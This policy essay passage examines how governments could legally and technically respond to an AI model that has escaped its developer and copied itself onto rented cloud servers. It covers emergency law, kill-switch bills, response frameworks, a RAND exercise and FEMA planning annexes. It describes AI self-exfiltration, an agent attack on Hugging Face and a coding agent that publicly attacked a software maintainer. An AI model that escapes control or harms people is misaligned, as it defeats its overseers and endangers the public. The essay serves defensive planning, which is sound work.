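Britain's general law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, is much broader. It defines an emergency to include any event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare. The kinds of damage it lists include loss of life, damage to property, and disruption to energy, communications, health services or the supply of money. The definition does not depend on the cause, so an AI system that threatened to shut down hospitals would fit.

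Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including seizing or destroying property, with or without compensation. Ministers could order the operator of a data centre near London to disconnect the copied model or to let engineers search its machines. They would first have to conclude that the emergency had begun or was about to begin, that the need was urgent, and that existing laws might be too slow or too weak. The regulations must be proportionate. They expire after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days at most.

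A general law can therefore provide the authority to stop an AI system without mentioning AI, which is good evidence that such an emergency does not necessarily need its own statute. But ministers may be slow to use such a sweeping power. For COVID-19 they instead relied on public health law and asked Parliament for the Coronavirus Act, which they had time to do because they had some weeks' notice of the disease. Ministers would also need reasons to believe that an AI system threatened serious damage, and these would be harder to find if it was paying its bills without drawing attention.

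The British law also has little force abroad, so a data centre in Singapore could ignore an order from London.

### The new American task force

It is also uncertain who in the American government would give such an order. In 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommended that the government clarify which agencies are responsible for what and create a unit to coordinate departments in an AI emergency. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that might seem to fill that role. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

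Trump's announcement focused more on coordination than on emergencies. He wanted the group to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead, but did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The group will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, religious organisations and consumers, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

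By December the group had given the developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor might notice that a company was protecting its model weights poorly, so this requirement could help prevent an escape, but it doesn't specify who would call the cloud providers after one. The intelligence director could combine reports from several agencies, but the group does not include CISA.

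### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed clearer powers in four bills, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them at the start of December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, dates from July 2026 and deals more directly with emergencies.

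| Bill | Emergency response | Release and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a company to limit or shut down a model | Companies would have to keep the technical ability to do so |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model | Government staff would test models inside companies before use |
| FRONTIER Act | The July version allowed temporary orders against models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk | Independent organisations would assess the largest developers |
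| MONITOR Act | Its power to block models centres on their release | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |

The MONITOR Act is mainly a licensing law. It might keep a dangerous model off the market, but the copied model escaped before its developer asked for permission to release it.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and one Republican, combines oversight with what Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, calls "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals. They note that the emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until those measures start, the commerce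 secretary could order a halt but would lack the testing and reporting that would help show when one was necessary.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act set out its emergency procedure in the most detail. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would first have to find a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in an incident such as escaping its developer's control. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. If the company asked for a hearing on either order, the secretary would have to justify it there. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

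One clause in that version could have made it harder to respond to an escaped model. It made the new procedure the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. But the procedure's orders applied to developers, and a cloud provider does not become a developer by renting a machine to a copy of the model. Officials might have lost the option to interpret the Defense Production Act or IEEPA broadly, without gaining any power over the cloud provider whose help they needed.

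The Kill Switch Act would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Roll Call reports that emergencies would include a loss of control, that CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered, and that a company could pay up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. But Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says the power would apply when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. If so, the power might not cover the copied model, which its developer never released, or the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

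The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that requiring a kill switch would create danger instead of removing it. A shutdown system could become a target for hackers, particularly if hospitals or utilities depended on the model it controlled. The objection hardly matters for the copied model, because a switch on the developer's computers would not affect a copy elsewhere.

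Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The criticism is fair for most of the bills. An order to the developer works at the third step of their ladder, but an escape matters most once that step has failed.

### New powers or a broad reading of old ones

The best argument for relying on existing law is that a president can use it today, while Congress may take years to pass a bill. The export controls of June 2026 show that an agency can use an old power creatively. Broad laws can also cover emergencies that nobody has described. If Congress writes a narrow definition of a rogue model, the first serious escape may fall outside it.

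But an improvised legal argument is most likely to fail against a company that does not want to comply, which is when officials need it. The Supreme Court's decision on tariffs increases that risk. Lawyers would also need time to choose among the four statutes and write an order that fits one of them. A clear legal power would save that time even if no company challenged it, and would reassure a cloud provider that it could act without being sued by its customers.

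Congress could provide this authority with a fairly short law. The law would have to cover whoever runs the computers as well as whoever built the model. It should let officials demand customer records and order companies to disconnect a particular account or group of machines. It could also protect companies that obey in good faith, much as the Year 2000 disclosure law protected those that shared information. Congress could add the same power to existing laws on cyber incidents or disasters, so it would not need to create a separate emergency system for AI.

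Any such power could be abused. A president who can disconnect a dangerous AI system at short notice might also disconnect a political opponent's website. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) argues that Congress should place tighter limits on emergency powers in general. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is a reasonable model for those limits. It provides for written reasons, short time limits, a hearing and court review, all of which can follow an urgent order without delaying it.

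## Dedicated scenarios and technical responders

A law can oblige a cloud provider to disconnect the copied model, but someone first has to work out which machines it is running on. Several researchers think this work differs enough from other emergency work to need a dedicated plan, with its own scenarios and technical responders. Their case has four premises:

1. Some tasks in responding to loss of control do not arise in other emergencies.
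2. A government could not improvise those tasks in time.
3. The harm could be very large.
4. Preparing costs little by comparison.

If all four hold, a government should write such a plan and practise it before anything escapes.

### Objections to the four premises

**Unusual tasks.** Loss of control can require officials to find every copy of a program, cut the copies off before they can move, and check that none remains on a forgotten machine. No flood or epidemic requires this work, but other AI emergencies may. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, scenarios in which people used AI to seize power required the same forms of containment. Officials may still be unprepared for these tasks, even if they are not unique to loss of control.

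The pilot's raters thought a competent government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities they examined. Hugging Face's staff did cope with an unfamiliar AI attacker in July 2026 without a special plan, but they were defending computers they knew well, and a government team would have to search other people's. Critics can also object that a plan written for today's models will be wrong about next year's, much as Britain's influenza plan was wrong about COVID-19. This is a good reason to keep detailed technical instructions out of the plan, but draft court papers and night-time phone numbers for cloud providers go out of date more slowly.

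Experts disagree about whether an AI system could ever do catastrophic damage on its own. Even if one could, a plan is worth having only if it would prevent a good part of the damage, and the worst escapes may be the ones that no plan could stop.

Suppose a plan and a team to carry it out cost $200 million a year, and a serious escape would cause $1 trillion in damage. If the team would prevent a tenth of the damage, or $100 billion, the plan would pay for itself when the yearly chance of an escape is above 0.2%. If the team would prevent only a thousandth, or $1 billion, the chance would have to be above 20%. These figures are invented, but people who agree about the danger could easily differ this widely on how much damage a team would prevent, because nobody has measured it. A false alarm could also interrupt services that people need, and officials who spend time on AI would have less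 time for hurricanes.

### What the early proposals contain

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues set their loss-of-control scenario inside an AI company. A new model speeds up the company's AI research about tenfold, and the safety team fears that the model will soon be able to break out and copy itself to a remote data centre. The team asks for a pause, but the managers refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to call.

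Many of the ten recommendations would help officials learn of such a danger early. A government agency would regularly interview employees at the leading developers, perhaps every month. Trained staff would answer a hotline, and inspectors would work inside the companies, as they do in the nuclear industry. Officials would also write plans for specific AI scenarios, decide what should trigger them, and hold drills. In the first 48 hours after a warning, the government would halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts.

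Those steps make sense while the model is still on the company's computers, but they help little with the copied model, whose weights have already left. Wasil and colleagues recognise this difficulty in a second scenario, in which a foreign state steals a model. They argue that most preparation for a theft should go into preventing it, because a government has few options once the weights have spread.

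Somani and colleagues cover more of the response, from detection through escalation to containment. They want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, share information about computing resources, and consider making developers report incidents. Developers would write rules for raising an alarm, train staff to use them, and prepare containment measures that are quick and flexible. Somani and colleagues also think containment requires advances in technical AI safety, so a government could follow all their advice on planning and still not know how to stop a capable model that had spread.

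Another 2025 RAND paper, *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning*, by Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, argues that this planning is urgent. Gruetzemacher describes it as an initial outline that focuses on the institutions and governance a response would need, and considers the playbook by Stix and colleagues more thorough and specific.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes how a company would hand an incident over to the government. A developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could then coordinate an emergency containment. The agency could later demand information and make all relevant developers improve their security. The deadline is short compared with those in most regulation, but an escaped model could make many copies of itself in a day.

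The proposals also need a signal that starts the response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These are better grounds for opening an investigation than for shutting down a network, because a model can deceive its users without having escaped.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 gives more detail on what to shut down and in what order. It targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI system needs to survive and operate. The method depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

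For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that operators install beforehand, similar to the emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors. The circuit-breakers should be easy to reset, and if one fails, it should leave the AI systems disconnected.

Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate deliberately against an adversarial AI system, with higher-level leaders approving more drastic measures. The idea comes from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

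Both methods have three classes of severity:

| Class | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalating measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: measures affect one data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and points at which a person must approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against the rogue one |
| 1: significant restrictions on essential infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing, international action |
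| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

A Class 0 measure might be enough if the copied model were in a single rented account, but officials would probably need Class 1 if it had spread to hundreds of machines in a dozen countries. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between, because a system able to leave one data centre is unlikely to stop at two or three.

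This makes the first hours especially valuable. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet set up backups. It still depends on computers that responders can identify. A plan that saves a day at this stage could achieve more than a much larger effort a month later.

The framework puts containment before neutralisation. Until responders had finished both, they would keep the restrictions in place or restart computers in a limited "safe mode" for checks. If they could never be sure they had finished, they could leave some networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would choose this unless the damage had already been enormous.

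The framework's biggest gap is at the start of a response, when officials have to know whether they are facing an accident or an adversary. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification for later work. If officials mistook an adversary for an accident, they might reset the circuit-breakers and reconnect the adversary. If they made the opposite mistake, they might keep hospitals offline for weeks to contain a fault that had already ended.

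Automatic measures would also produce false alarms. If each of 500 data centres had a circuit-breaker that tripped by mistake once every 1,000 days on average, one would trip about every other day. Operators could probably tolerate this if they could reset it in minutes, but few people would accept a similar risk from a switch that divided the national network. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, and that governments could introduce the smaller ones now with fairly little political difficulty. Preparing the escalating measures would be harder because they need approval at the national-security level.

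The framework's scope is also unclear. Gruetzemacher adopts the narrow definition of loss of control, but Class 0 includes cases that a developer could easily stop. The framework also contains little about how countries would coordinate, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges is one of its most significant limitations.

### Measures of last resort

A government would have few good tools against the worst kind of AI escape. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered a hypothetical AI system that threatens both human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the government. The paper examines three measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

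The most extreme measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would create a strong pulse over about 100,000 km². Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million km², would take about 150 explosions. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, so computers inside a data centre might survive while the power grid outside failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

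Shutting down the internet might slow the AI system's spread, but the internet has many alternative routes, and a shutdown would disrupt services people need. The third measure is to release other AI programs, either to hunt the rogue system or to multiply and compete with it for computing power. Nobody knows whether this would work, and the new programs might also escape control.

Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread worldwide, and that governments need to coordinate before a crisis. He deliberately excluded local measures, such as dividing a network or cutting power to a data centre, so his analysis does not show that officials would fail against the copied model in its first days. It does weaken the argument that the scale of the harm justifies a dedicated plan, because a response plan would help least in the most harmful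 cases.

These proposals are not fully independent of one another. Vermeer also worked on the RAND paper with Boudreaux, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's analysis before publication. Their shared view that governments should plan is still informed opinion, but it comes partly from a small group of people who read one another's work.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND researchers also tested how people with government and policy experience might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes their exercise, Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Players took the roles of the president's senior national security advisers. Each run lasted about two hours and needed no preparation.

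In the first turn, a huge cyberattack strikes driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, amid reports of similar attacks around the world. The players do not know who is responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

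Uncertainty about the cause of the attack dominated the first turn. If China was responsible, players would have regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players would have wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, players would have wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time.

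So the players also looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whatever the cause. They suggested strengthening the cyber-defences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. However, isolating a data centre could do real harm if hospitals relied on it.

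Smith and colleagues compiled a list of the capabilities that players wanted. Many of them would also be useful against a human attacker.

| Capability | Runs in which players raised it | Use against a human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down selected robots, vehicles and infrastructure | All four | Yes |
| Analysing an AI system quickly and tracing its origin | All four | Yes, if the attacker used AI |
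| Deterring other countries from exploiting the crisis | Number not reported | Yes |
| Counterattacking a rogue AI | All four | Little |
| Communicating securely if ordinary networks fail | One | Yes |
| Switching to backups for finance, food and health care | All four | Yes |
| Talking privately with China about a rogue AI | All four | Little |

They also wanted five playbooks, or prepared plans for parts of the response: messages to the public, international cooperation, the shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure, continued work on AI for cyber-defence, and rules for fighting an AI system. Players disagreed about the public messages. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the response needed.

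The exercise therefore supports both sides. Players wanted a detailed plan ready before the crisis, and they thought the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for one. But they wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines regardless of who had attacked them. A plan that officials could use only after confirming a loss of control would not have helped in the first turn.

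The breach at Hugging Face makes the players' confusion believable, since the company learned whose AI was responsible only because OpenAI recognised its own agents. A government could not count on a similar admission if the developer was in a hostile country or had not noticed the escape.

The exercise is weak evidence for any particular plan. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and only 17 were current or former government officials. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI and its policy implications, and many of the officials had worked on AI or shown an interest in it. Players who specialised in hurricanes might have asked for different things.

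The scenario also shaped the players' answers. The designers decided how far the AI agents would spread, and by the second turn the agents had spread so widely that players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Davis's planning method would have made players choose between secure communications, national backups and a new analysis team, but the game set no budget, so they could ask for all three.

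No group played the same crisis with a plan already in place, so the exercise shows what the players felt they lacked, but not whether having it would have saved anyone. Smith and colleagues intend to give future players better tools for tracing an attack, or ready-made playbooks to criticise. If groups with a playbook acted sooner or made fewer serious mistakes, that would be much stronger evidence for a dedicated plan.

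### What technical responders would do

A technical team responding to the copied model would first confirm which model it was. They could compare its files with the developer's, or study its behaviour if they didn't have its files. They would then look for the accounts, payments and stolen passwords it had used, and ask cloud providers to search for the same signs elsewhere.

Next, the team would try to freeze all known copies at once, since shutting them down one by one could warn the rest. They would keep one copy on an isolated computer for study. The players in RAND's exercise also wanted to capture and analyse versions of the rogue AI, partly to learn whether the attack was an accident. Finally, the team would search for dormant copies and keep watching after the networks reopened.

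Few people have practised responding to AI loss of control, and the players noted that most AI specialists work for private companies. The developer's engineers know how the model behaves, what it could do in tests and which tools it could reach. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without significant new regulation, only developers are likely to stop an adversarial system before it requires more than Class 0 measures.

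A developer that leads the response has reasons to play down the problem. Each additional copy of the model it finds may add to its legal liability, and it may lose more customers each day the emergency lasts. It may also want to keep a valuable model that officials would rather delete. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by letting the developer help with the search while someone else decides when the search is over. Engineers from a rival company would have the right skills, but they would see the developer's trade secrets and might benefit from its embarrassment.

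### The Nuclear Emergency Support Team

The United States has built a specialist team for a rare emergency before. In the early 1970s, extortionists claimed to have nuclear bombs in American cities. *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at Nuclear Emergency Support Team* describes a letter threatening to destroy Orlando unless the writer received $1 million. Another extortionist demanded $200,000 to reveal the location of a bomb in Boston. Both threats were fake, but they led the government to create the Nuclear Emergency Search Team in 1974. It is now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) and is part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Energy Department.

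A November 1974 memo made the Atomic Energy Commission's Nevada office responsible for searching for lost or stolen nuclear weapons and responding to bomb threats, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). The team that did this work was so secret that Congress did not learn of it for three years.

The team's duties resemble what an AI team would have to do. According to NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)*, members search for and identify nuclear material, assess suspected devices, help make them safe, and pack them for transport. Most have other government jobs as scientists, law enforcement officers or regulators, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NPR highlights Nuclear Emergency Support Team*. An Energy Department official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024), that the team was ready to deploy at any hour.

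A government could copy this arrangement by training a reserve of AI specialists who keep their ordinary jobs. A reserve would be cheaper than a permanent team, and its members' skills would stay current. NEST can recruit from government laboratories because the US government developed nuclear weapons itself, but many of the AI specialists would have to come from private companies. The government would therefore need contracts, security checks and rules on conflicts of interest in place before an emergency.

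Searching for an AI model also differs from searching for a bomb. NEST members carry gamma and neutron detectors, according to *Nuclear Emergency Support Team, United States*, but a model on a rented computer emits no radiation. Unlike a bomb, a model might also move or copy itself. The science of nuclear weapons changes slowly, whereas an AI team could find that half of what it learned last year no longer applies.

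NEST's origin shows that a government can prepare for a catastrophe before one happens. It is weaker evidence on whether such teams succeed, since the threats that inspired this one were fake. NEST provides technical help to the wider federal response and does not replace it. A government could therefore have specialist AI responders without creating a separate emergency system for them.

### What government institutes can do now

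Government AI institutes are the obvious place for such a team. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote that the American and British institutes were developing teams to test the abilities of advanced models. These testers could help responders judge what an escaped model might do. But companies chose what access to give them, and Wasil and colleagues doubted that the institutes would get reliable access to models that companies used only internally. The institutes might never have seen the copied model, which its developer never released.

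Testing a model in a laboratory is also different from finding it on a stranger's computer. CNAS recommends that the US government increase CAISI's funding and make it the lead agency for coordinating work on AI risks. This would give other agencies a source of expertise independent of the developer. CAISI would still depend on cloud providers for records and on people with the legal authority to act on its findings.

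Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre are already working on how to respond to AI incidents. The combination makes sense because the institute knows how models behave and the centre knows how to deal with intruders.

### What AI companies are planning

AI companies have begun to build ways to stop their own systems in an emergency. The procedures OpenAI tightened after the Hugging Face breach include a monitor that reads its AI agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

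This is close to Gruetzemacher's idea of a circuit-breaker. It could stop an agent before it escaped if the agent's written reasoning revealed what it was doing. But it would not reach a copy running on somebody else's computer.

Companies are also preparing for the political aftermath of a disaster. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Such forecasts are hard to assess, but the people making them can see models and incidents that the public cannot.

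The planning included worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of new regulation passing at that point and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company held preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and did not regard those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not mention any arrangement to lend engineers to the government or help it find a model that had left a company's computers.

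## A general plan with an AI annex

A government could arrange to borrow AI companies' engineers by adding an annex to its existing emergency plan, without writing a whole new one. Responders would shelter and treat people as they would after any disaster, and would follow the annex to find and stop the AI system.

### How FEMA builds a plan

FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), usually called CPG 101, is a guide for states, cities and other local governments. The most common plan format has three parts. The base plan describes the emergency organisation and its policies. Functional annexes cover jobs that many disasters require, such as communications or damage assessment. Hazard-specific annexes cover what is specific to one hazard, such as an earthquake or a pandemic.

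FEMA tells planners not to repeat in a hazard annex what is in a functional annex. For example, the mutual aid annex covers how a city borrows crews and equipment from its neighbours, and the pandemic annex adds a warning that the neighbours may need all their crews and equipment themselves.

A hazard annex can be very short. FEMA calls terrorism "a motivation rather than a mode of attack", because fire crews and ambulances respond to a terrorist's chemical release much as they would to an accidental one. The terrorism annex therefore mainly covers additional concerns, such as the criminal investigation and the risk of a second attack.

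The format also combines function-based and scenario-based planning, which critics and defenders of all-hazards planning tend to treat as opposed. Planners work out the common functions first, then typically use scenarios to write the hazard annexes.

FEMA's earlier *State and Local Guide (SLG) 101* also encouraged communities to cover all their hazards in one plan instead of relying on stand-alone plans. The approach has outlasted the March 2025 executive order against all-hazards planning. ICMA (2026), an association of local government managers, was still recommending CPG 101 to municipalities in July 2026. A state could add an AI annex without waiting for the federal government, because CPG 101 lets communities add an annex for any hazard that their own analysis identifies.

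### The nuclear and radiological annex

The federal government also has annexes, such as FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), which supplements the general federal plan for response and recovery. The 2023 annex replaced the Department of Homeland Security's *Nuclear/radiological incident annex to the Response and Recovery Federal interagency operational plans* (2016), which was part of a series that also covered biological incidents and power outages.

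First, it adds a list of lead agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission leads for a power station it licenses, the Department of Defense for weapons in its custody, and NASA for radioactive material on its own spacecraft. The Environmental Protection Agency leads for many of the cases not assigned to another agency, including some sites whose owners can no longer pay for a response. If a state calls the wrong agency, that agency has to notify the right one. The copied model would probably be one of these unassigned cases, because its developer no longer controls it and the cloud provider never knowingly accepted it. No American agency is responsible for ownerless AI systems.

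The annex also sets out how a response begins. The owner of a nuclear site is usually the first to know of an accident, and the law requires companies licensed by the commission to report it. A federal coordinator then judges how much help the site needs on a four-level scale, from none to a presidential declaration under the Stafford Act. If terrorism is possible, officials treat the incident as terrorism until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI director, decides otherwise. This lets them start responding without a long argument about the cause.

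FEMA lists specialist bodies that the general plan does not need, such as a federal centre for monitoring radiation and an advisory team on the environment, food and health. It also explains how radiation changes ordinary emergency work. Rescuers can stay in some areas only briefly, and frightened people outside the danger zone may flee and block the roads.

The nuclear annex "does not create new authorities", though it cites dozens of existing ones, including the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It could assign duties because Congress had already created a regulator and put legal obligations on licensed owners. An AI annex could list the powers officials should try first, but only Congress could fill the gaps in those powers. No one has had to use the nuclear annex after a nuclear explosion in an American city, so it doesn't prove that the model works in the worst case.

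### When a hazard needs an annex

FEMA's rule against repetition suggests that a hazard deserves its own annex if the response needs tasks, legal powers, skills or warning signs that the general plan lacks. The difference has to change what responders do, because every hazard is unusual in some way. If an existing annex covers most of the problem, planners can add a few paragraphs to it.

The copied model is one example of an AI emergency. In a second, an electricity company's own AI agent misreads its sensors and disconnects power lines across a state. In a third, someone uses an AI model to help make a dangerous virus, which then spreads.

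| | Copied model | AI-caused power failure | AI-assisted epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Find every copy, cut it off and check that none remains | Switch off the agent and run the grid without it | Stop the model from helping anyone else |
| New powers | Orders to whoever runs the machines | Few, since the company wants its power back | Few, since investigators can seek a warrant for the developer's records |
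| New skills | Recognising the model by its files or behaviour | Running the grid by hand | Little beyond medical and laboratory work |
| New warning signs | Missing weights, or a copy on a rented machine | None; the lights go out | Few; doctors notice unusual illness |
| Result | An annex | A paragraph in the power outage annex | A paragraph in the biological annex |

The power failure needs little from an AI annex because the company still controls the computers. FEMA's power outage annex deals with the effects of a long blackout and leaves restoring electricity to others, so emergency managers could use it without knowing that AI was involved. The epidemic raises one new problem, which is that nobody can withdraw the model's weights if the developer has published them. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can restrict access at once. Doctors would treat the patients the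 same way in either case.

The copied model meets all four criteria. The best argument against a separate annex is that these additions could go into the cyber incident annex, which many of the same people would use. FEMA describes that annex as covering intentional events on computer networks, and notes that accidents can cause cyber incidents too. Having written instructions matters more than which annex they are in, so putting the AI material there would be reasonable as long as it covered the search for copies outside the victims' networks.

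### Deciding when to start

Warning signs are the hardest of the four to write down. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident calls for international action. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three results: escalate, alert or discard. An alert means sharing information or offering support.

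Under the third criterion, an incident goes straight to escalation if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights have leaked, or the developer has lost control of it. Nobody has to confirm harm first. The idea comes from international health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

Laws on AI incidents mostly apply only at a later stage of an incident. In California, leaked weights count as a critical incident only if they lead to death, injury or property damage. A developer can detect the leak but can't see what a copy of the model does on someone else's computer, so it might never find out that it was required to report.

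Gomez and colleagues think escalation before harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. The copied model probably meets the first and third conditions. People who doubt that an AI system could do catastrophic damage would dispute that it meets the second.

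A government could avoid much of this dispute by requiring stronger evidence for more disruptive steps. A credible report of copied weights could be enough for officials to ask a cloud provider to freeze one account, since the provider can reverse the freeze within minutes. Before closing a data centre, they might require proof that copies were running there and that the provider could not isolate them.

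Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten documented incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. Their example of loss of control was an AI coding agent that researched a software maintainer and attacked him publicly after he rejected its work. They classified this case as an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, which would make it hard to tell whether anyone still controlled the agent. An official could have the same difficulty in the first hours of an escape.

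This was a paper exercise in which the designers applied their own criteria, and none of the ten cases involved a model that had copied itself to other machines. Some results also depend on interpretation. For example, a flood of sexualised deepfakes was classed as "escalate" because of its combined severity, although it did not reach the required level in any single category of harm.

Good criteria are also useless without the information needed to apply them. Developers see most of the early signs and have the least reason to report them, so Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting.

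### What an AI annex could contain

An annex for the copied model could fit on a few pages. Experience from past emergencies would support some of its instructions, but others would be little more than sensible guesses.

| Instruction | Support |
|---|---|
| Start when a developer or cloud provider credibly reports a copy outside the developer's control. | Precedent in disease reporting; a paper test by Gomez and colleagues |
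| Treat the report as genuine until a named official rules it out. | Precedent in the nuclear annex |
| Put one agency in charge of the search and FEMA in charge of helping victims. | Evidence from Hurricane Katrina that unclear duties cost time; the choice of agencies is a judgment |
| Call the developer and the main cloud providers within an hour. | Evidence from the Hugging Face breach that companies need to compare information; the time limit is a judgment |
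| Use draft orders to get customer records and disconnect machines. | Legal analysis, untested in an AI escape |
| Freeze all known copies together and keep one for study. | Judgment |
| Use radios and a printed telephone list if the model may be on official networks. | RAND exercises that exposed a lack of fallbacks |
| Reopen networks only after a team independent of the developer has finished searching. | Judgment; nobody knows how long a copy might lie dormant |

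The evidence is strongest for instructions about people, such as who is in charge and whom to call, and weakest for the steps that deal directly with the AI system. Exercises are the cheapest way to improve the evidence for those steps. The annex would also have to name the technical responders, who might be a reserve like the one that serves the nuclear response team.

FEMA wants planners to say what officials should do if a key assumption turns out to be false. An AI annex would probably assume that the developer cooperates and that the model needs a data centre. If the model could run on home computers, officials might never find every copy, so they would do better to put more effort into protecting hospitals and power stations.

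The public version should leave out some details, such as how responders would search for a model, because the model could read them in its training data or online. The nuclear annex is public but refers to classified presidential guidelines, and an AI annex could keep its search methods in a similar restricted document.

### China's general plan

China has gone further than the United States in bringing AI into its general emergency system. It has a national emergency plan with specialised plans under it, such as one for natural disaster relief. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and rebuilding.

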